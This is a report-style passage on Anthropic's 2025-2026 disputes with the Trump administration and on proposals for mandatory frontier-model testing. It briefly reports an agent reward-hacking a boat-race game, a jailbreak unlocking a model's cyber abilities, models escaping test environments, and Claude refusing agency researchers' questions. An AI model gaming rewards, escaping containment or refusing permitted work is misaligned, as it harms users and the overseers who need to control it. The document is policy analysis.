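As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final defence bill, and both chambers still had to pass it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the Match Act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

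## Conflict with the Trump administration, October 2025 to August 2026

By autumn 2025, Anthropic had opposed the Trump administration over state AI laws and chip sales to China. In October the dispute turned to the company's motives. Over the next eight months, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's products, and a Commerce Department order led the company to withdraw its two most capable models.

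### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

On 13 October 2025 Clark, then still head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, he wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

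Clark worried mainly about control of AI systems. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting a barrel, so it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thought a language model trained to be helpful poses the same problem, because developers can reward only a rough approximation of what they want. He added that models had begun to write some of the code used to build their successors. He also said his policy views did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

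Clark's proposals were modest by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned models. He also wanted the companies to listen more to unions and religious leaders. But he wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that a transparency regime should exist before a crisis.

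The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported. Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the companies it oversees, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening the public to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups.

His post offered little support for this, but Anthropic's record allows a stronger case than he made. Fear of AI makes legislators want a law, and much of the evidence behind that fear comes from Anthropic's own tests, which outsiders often cannot repeat. Legislators know little about what a safety plan should contain, so they borrow from the plans of companies that already have them. The resulting law requires little new work from those companies, while competitors have to catch up. All of this could happen without anyone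 lying, and Clark's remark about a crisis fits this account well.

Anthropic's defenders mostly vouched for its sincerity, which left open whether the company would benefit from the rules it supported. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides disagreed about the nature of the technology. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", according to Fortune (2025).

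### Amodei's reply

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that sensible rules now could spare AI the restrictive reaction the nuclear industry had faced. His argument implies that Anthropic has a commercial reason to want early regulation, but other AI companies would benefit just as much.

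A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a longer reply that mostly listed points of agreement with the administration. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company had offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. It had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei had attended an energy summit with the president in Pennsylvania. He quoted Vice President JD Vance on maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms. He also answered the claim that Claude leans left by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

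All this was evidence that Anthropic was not a partisan opponent, but it did not address the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei answered that charge mainly by noting that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic's customers include start-ups. He did not mention Clark's essay, and so did not answer the accusation of fear-mongering.

### Whom the rules bound and what they cost

The best test of Sacks's charge is to compare what Anthropic supported with what it resisted, and to ask who would have paid.

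| Measure | Anthropic's position | Who had to comply | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Audits and possible lawsuits, had Newsom signed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Small, because it already published a safety policy and system cards |
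| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Criticised it | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | A ban on unreasonably risky releases and fines of up to $30 million |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Welcomed it | Large frontier developers, with audits above $500 million in revenue | An annual outside audit |
| Chip export controls | Wanted them stricter | Chip companies and foreign buyers | Little, and possibly a better supply of chips |
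| Refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies | Adopted it voluntarily | Only Anthropic | Lost revenue |
| Limits on military use of Claude | Insisted on two | Only Anthropic | Its Pentagon business |

None of the state laws that Anthropic supported put heavy duties on ordinary start-ups. SB 53 did bind Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so its 2025 revenue must have easily passed $500 million. The law also bound OpenAI and Google, which could afford to comply at least as easily as Anthropic.

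Brookings reports a worry that the $500 million revenue threshold creates a "regulatory cliff", giving companies a reason to stay just below it or restructure to avoid crossing it. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that the law counts a company's total revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a large retailer that trained one frontier model could face the full duties. Neither of these design weaknesses favours Anthropic over smaller companies.

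Critics could make a stronger case from Anthropic's own July 2025 outline, which set a lower revenue threshold than SB 53. A small developer earning $200 million would have faced the full duties under the outline but does not under SB 53.

Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence when he called the company principally responsible for the wave of state regulation. States were already considering hundreds of AI bills in 2024, when Anthropic's lobbying budget was still small. Many of the laws they passed dealt with deepfakes, discrimination or privacy, which were not the focus of its lobbying. Gizmodo saw little evidence that the company had single-handedly caused states to adopt AI protections.

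A narrower version of the charge is better supported. As Anthropic said, SB 53 mostly made existing practice compulsory. The company objected to the two bills that would have given a state real power over releases, SB 1047 as first written and the original RAISE Act. Safety advocates who think Anthropic weakens regulation make roughly the same complaint. The Illinois audits are the main exception, since they give an outsider a regular chance to find that the company broke its own policy.

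The positions that hurt Anthropic the most were restrictions it placed on itself. They did not apply to competitors, so they are hard to explain as regulatory capture, although a reputation for principle also has commercial value. By March 2026, one of these restrictions had put Anthropic's government business at risk.

### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The fullest account of the conflict that followed is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

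In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and kept those two.

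From early December until March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. He said the limit on weapons was needed because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

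In January, Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that all of the Pentagon's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. He had a serious argument, since military commanders need to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it, and elected governments, not suppliers, decide how to fight. But Anthropic's limits were in practice weaker than a veto. They existed only in the contract, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

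As head of national security policy, Chhabra probably helped to form the company's position, but his part is hard to trace because the court's account of the negotiations centres on Amodei and Heck. On 2 December, two days before the recorded emails begin, he had told senators that the United States needed AI for its military strength. The dispute was awkward for that argument because Anthropic was now refusing the military two uses of its AI.

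### Heck's account of the meeting with Hegseth

On 24 February 2026 Amodei and Heck met Hegseth. Heck described the meeting in written testimony that Anthropic filed with its motion, and the government did not dispute her account. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering.

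Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from defence contracts because they might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic could hardly be both a danger to military systems and indispensable to them, and the judge later relied on this contradiction.

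On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic said the government had historically reserved the designation for adversaries of the United States and had never publicly applied it to an American company.

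### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California it challenged the designation under section 3252 of the law on the armed forces. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

Organisations that rarely agree filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The filers listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* include the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The list also includes TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade groups that had opposed SB 53. These groups could disagree with Anthropic about safety laws and still fear a government that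 blacklisted suppliers over contract terms.

The California judge ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. Its lawyers had abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once a military system was using it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company had criticized it in the press. The judge found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model.

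On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, whereas FASCSA covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that FASCSA does not require bad intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could therefore limit what it would do. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.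 The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought FASCSA did require malicious intent.

The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The California judge thought he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought he was responding to a failed negotiation. Heck's account supports both views. According to Heck, Hegseth raised no security concern about the model, which suggests that the official reason came later, but he tied the threat to a contract term, which supports the view that speech was not the cause. The breadth of the sanctions is better evidence of punishment, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere.

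Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the Washington ruling could reach far beyond AI. The firm asks whether the same reasoning, that a supplier is a risk if it can limit its service, would apply to a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

The California injunction still blocks the broader sanctions, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts under FASCSA. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, calling the designation a "sham process" that would discourage developers from adopting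 safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

In November a think tank aligned with Trump took the government's side and argued for excluding Anthropic by citing the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI, warnings that Sacks had dismissed as fear-mongering (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant this one because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

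### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. The two had similar abilities, but Fable 5 had safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer "to ensure compliance", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

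The government's stated concern was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had found one that gave access to Fable 5's full cyber abilities. Officials told the press that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. According to Bracy, a senior official told Politico that the government had pleaded with the company for hours and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

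The dispute was partly about trust. Trump had recently signed an executive order asking developers to share frontier models with the government for a cybersecurity review. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The White House may have had another reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks.

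Anthropic agreed that the technique existed but said the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked Anthropic, without giving details, to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

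Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the ban took a useful tool away from people defending computer systems. Their letter supports Anthropic's position on the size of the risk, but it does not resolve the contradictions between the two sides' anonymous accounts of what was said on the phone.

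Sacks now accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety, eight months after accusing it of exaggerating the dangers of AI. Both accusations could be true, since a company could inflate the general threat from AI while playing down a flaw in its own product. But Anthropic's argument was also consistent with its earlier positions. It had accepted since 2024 that a government might act before harm occurred if there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and it denied that this jailbreak posed one.

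The directive amounted to using the power to block models, which California legislators had left out of SB 53 and New York had removed from the RAISE Act. The administration used export rules to do this, without a statute defining how dangerous a model must be before it can be blocked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Bracy that independent testing was needed in addition to companies' own blog posts. Independent tests might have quickly shown whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors.

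This time Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. It sent technical staff to Washington and held daily meetings with officials, and Tom Brown led the negotiations. The administration lifted the ban after about three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to what The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* calls "a set of security commitments". Anthropic could offer to fix a technical flaw in this dispute, whereas meeting the Pentagon's demand would have meant giving up a principle.

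### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic's lobbying grew quickly before the conflict became public. According to Gizmodo, it spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the quarter before. The House passed the moratorium on state AI laws that same quarter. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in all of 2025. OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had by the autumn of 2025.

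The company also looked for Republican allies. It hired Continental Strategy, a Washington lobbying firm, and used outside firms with ties to both parties. On 13 February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell to its board, according to the Washington Examiner. Liddell had been deputy chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first White House and had earlier held senior posts at Microsoft and General Motors. The appointment gave the company little protection, as Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude two weeks later.

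In the same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, more than six times what it spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. American law bars companies from giving their own money to federal candidates but lets them give unlimited sums to groups that campaign independently. The White House was fighting the group's position on preemption. The donation equaled roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Amodei had reported in October. It was also much smaller than the more than $100 million that Silicon Valley firms had already put into political groups promoting AI, a figure Gizmodo attributes to the Wall Street Journal.

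AnthroPAC, the employee-funded committee, can give money directly to candidates, but federal law limits these contributions to a few thousand dollars per election. It is more useful for getting members of both parties to listen than for deciding a race.

A sceptic can reasonably see this spending as the political side of the strategy Sacks described. But any company with federal contracts in a contested industry would be expected to spend money this way, and Anthropic's opponents spent more. Neither point shows whether the policies are good.

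### Why Anthropic hired Cuéllar

When Anthropic appointed Cuéllar on 4 August 2026, the export ban had ended about a month earlier and the Pentagon case was awaiting judgment in both courts. The company's spokesperson presented him as a consensus builder. Cuéllar said in a statement that policymakers had reached an "inflection point" on AI governance. He had worked on efforts to control nuclear weapons, and The Next Web noted that some AI leaders see such efforts as a model for governing AI.

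Cuéllar's job also covers the growing number of countries where Anthropic operates, and the June directive had made that work harder. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Anthropic cannot promise foreign customers uninterrupted access without a stable understanding with Washington, so Cuéllar's success abroad depends partly on repairing relations with the administration.

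## From transparency to mandatory testing: the proposals of June to October 2026

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government a legal way to stop the release of dangerous models. It made the request in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which accompanied a new essay by Dario Amodei. The transparency rules the company had supported in 2025 left every release decision to the developer. In the autumn, Anthropic turned the framework into a draft federal bill, which critics who wanted strict rules found weaker than one already before the House.

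### Why transparency was no longer enough

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that anyone writing a detailed AI law in 2023 or 2024 would have had to guess. Anthropic already believed that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or might misbehave on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law could have forced companies into pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency rules would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write precise laws.

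By June 2026 he thought the evidence now existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He thought biological risks might follow soon, and that serious risks from models acting on their own might come soon after that. The evidence was therefore strongest for cyberattacks, and the case for regulating the other dangers still relied on a forecast. The cybersecurity experts who opposed the June order called Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding software flaws, which favors a rule covering all AI companies over restrictions on one.

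Amodei also gave a political reason for the earlier restraint. Most policymakers and companies had seen AI as an ordinary technology, and disclosure rules, export controls and data on jobs had "felt like all that was possible". This probably explains more than the lack of knowledge does, because he had already asked the Senate to require tests before release in July 2023. The essay omits that request and presents transparency as the conclusion Anthropic reached at the time. In June 2026 he was returning to an old position, with much more detail about who would do the testing and what would happen after a bad result.

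In his August 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei had predicted that rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two to three years. In June 2026 he wrote that the time had come, and named the Federal Aviation Administration as the model. He thought governments might eventually need harsher measures if the most powerful systems became more like nuclear material than airliners, but that legislators should start with the dangers already emerging.

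### What developers would have to do

Anthropic's framework covers companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations per second would reach it in about four months.

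The spending test, which Anthropic had first suggested in July 2025, would cover laboratories with heavy funding but little revenue. These laboratories have only light duties under SB 53. Anthropic also suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, since the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Developers would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons;
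- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

Anthropic's list omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that SB 53 covers, but adds automated research. Even if a model that is good at research harms nobody itself, it could leave less time to prepare for the other dangers.

Developers would publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic proposed that the public version of each risk report should let readers reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach with all of the company's information. Companies would also have to certify every year that they had followed their own safety frameworks. Fines would grow with a company's global revenue, whereas SB 53 caps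 penalties at $1 million per violation.

The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, as in California. Anthropic had objected to 72-hour deadlines in both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Under the June text, a developer might not have to report a model's escape from a test environment unless the model had deceived the developer or hurt someone.

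Anthropic now supported much broader whistleblower protections than in 2024, when it asked California for narrow ones that left out contractors. The framework protects contractors as well as employees and lets them report any activity that poses a serious risk to public safety.

### Independent evaluators

Each covered developer would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator regularly within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. The developer could prevent the evaluator from revealing confidential information but generally not from criticising the developer.

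The framework's evaluator would judge the danger itself, which goes further than the Illinois audits. A company can pass those audits by following its own plan, even if the plan is weak.

Anthropic acknowledged that a mature body of evaluators does not yet exist. It proposed funding evaluations through government money or a common industry fund, so that evaluators would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. It also warned against "evaluator shopping", in which a company seeks out the least demanding evaluator. Clark and Hadfield had described much the same danger in 2020. An agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones to developers. A government body could also eventually do the evaluations itself. Amodei's essay lists Clark and Hadfield's "regulatory markets" as one way to organise the testing.

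Under the security parts of the framework, developers would protect their model weights, have their defences tested regularly and tell the government about attempts to copy their models by distillation. Anthropic also wanted public investment in stockpiles, disease surveillance and safer infrastructure, because a law on developers would not stop attackers from getting a capability some other way.

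### The power to block a model

Anthropic was less definite about enforcement. It said that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offered legislators a set of options. An agency would review developers' reports and the independent evaluations, and could act in four situations:

1. The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
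2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on the market. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court for every remedy and forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly before a judge.

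The comparison with aviation is loose. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, whereas under the framework a developer could release a model without anyone's approval. If the agency could not act on its own opinion, it would also have no grounds to intervene when a qualified evaluator with enough access missed a danger.

The order against Fable 5 soon confirmed that Anthropic had good reason to ask for limits. The Commerce Department did not have to apply a published standard, wait for an independent evaluation or treat competitors' models the same way. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI and argued that it made federal legislation more urgent.

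### Anthropic's conditions for overriding state laws

Anthropic had said since 2024 that a federal law could preempt state laws, but not how strong the federal law had to be. In June it said Congress should leave state laws alone unless lawmakers enacted a "rigorous" regime for catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic defined a rigorous regime as one that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

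Even then, Congress should override state laws only on the subjects it regulates, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reports. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. A developer that obeys the federal rules should still be open to lawsuits under state law. The section ends with a sentence that critics quoted back at the company in October: "Absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate."

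### The Great American AI Act

Six days earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released their own plan, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

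Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have imposed federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, defined using California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would also have forced the most powerful laboratories to open up their models.

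Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would help enforce the new rules. But the freeze would also have displaced California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI content. Neither law is about catastrophes, so the draft was broader than Anthropic's conditions allowed. The draft did address Amodei's June 2025 objection that the moratorium offered no federal policy to replace the states' laws.

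Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, which he called a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little protection to justify preemption. Both doubted, with some reason after the failures of 2025, that Congress would strengthen the rules as quickly as states could, though neither objected to federal regulation itself.

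### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight House committees at once, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill on catastrophic risk became the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, on an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She wanted companies to be required to disclose such incidents.

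The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides them into three tiers, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
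- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed *independent verification organisation* to assess its safety continuously.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. No state law lets an official set such requirements, except perhaps New York's, which gives its new office a general power to write rules. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, which is an odd choice if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

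An assessor would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the under secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified fall short, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check the findings. This resembles the market in private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020, in which licences depend on results. But the bill would also protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main incentive to assess carefully would have to be the threat of losing their licence.

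The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending one. A provisional order would last 45 days and take effect as soon as the developer received it. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

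Section 9 would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, protections for children, and state rules on the use of AI. The official summary refers to "new" obligations but says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which already exist. A court might have to decide how much of those laws would survive. The sponsors had replaced the June draft's freeze on all laws about AI development with a ban limited to these three areas, which is much closer to what Anthropic had asked for.

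In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. According to Semafor, there was a better chance for a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were drafting. Cruz, the author of the 2025 moratorium, described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

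### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic had also been sharing its own draft bill with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and described it on 16 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft put the framework into the form of a bill. It would require developers to test their models, publish their findings, maintain safety plans and a security programme, and protect whistleblowers.

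The process for stopping a dangerous model would work like this:

1. An evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and periodically assesses a laboratory and its models. The laboratory may pay it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. The department decides whether it agrees. It cannot stop the model itself.
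4. If it does agree, it asks a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
5. The judge can grant the request only if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The 72-hour rule resembles one in the FRONTIER Act, but the House bill counts from when an assessor decides that the risk exists. According to Reuters, Anthropic's draft counts from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator that found something alarming in the first week of a two-month review might have no duty to report it until the review was over.

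The draft would prohibit every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic had a recent reason to want this, since the Pentagon had blacklisted its products after a dispute over contract terms. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill would not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, the Commerce Department could still do what it did to Fable 5 in June, and the clause would protect Anthropic less than Politico's description suggests.

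The federal law would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The table compares the draft with the framework and the House bill.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Licensing suggested | Commerce Department licenses them | They register with the Commerce Department |
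| Protection against lenient evaluators | Ratings, random assignment and shared funding suggested | Conflict-of-interest rules, loss of licence, extra assessments | Payment cannot depend on the result |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, directly or through a court | The secretary of commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Danger required | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk at the same level |
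| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law as strong as the framework, on specific subjects | No new state duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | Overridden on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but considered it weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act. The comparison supports him. Both bills set the same level of harm, but the House bill gives the government more control over evaluators and lets it act before it has persuaded a judge.

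Parts of the draft were stricter than the June framework. After that summer's security incidents, Anthropic added a provision letting the court halt a model that a laboratory was using only internally, and a duty to report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, even if nobody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act already covered internal use and loss of control.

### A cyberattack that costs $700 million

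If criminals used a frontier model to break into the control systems of a regional power company, and the blackout caused $700 million of damage but no deaths or serious injuries, the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

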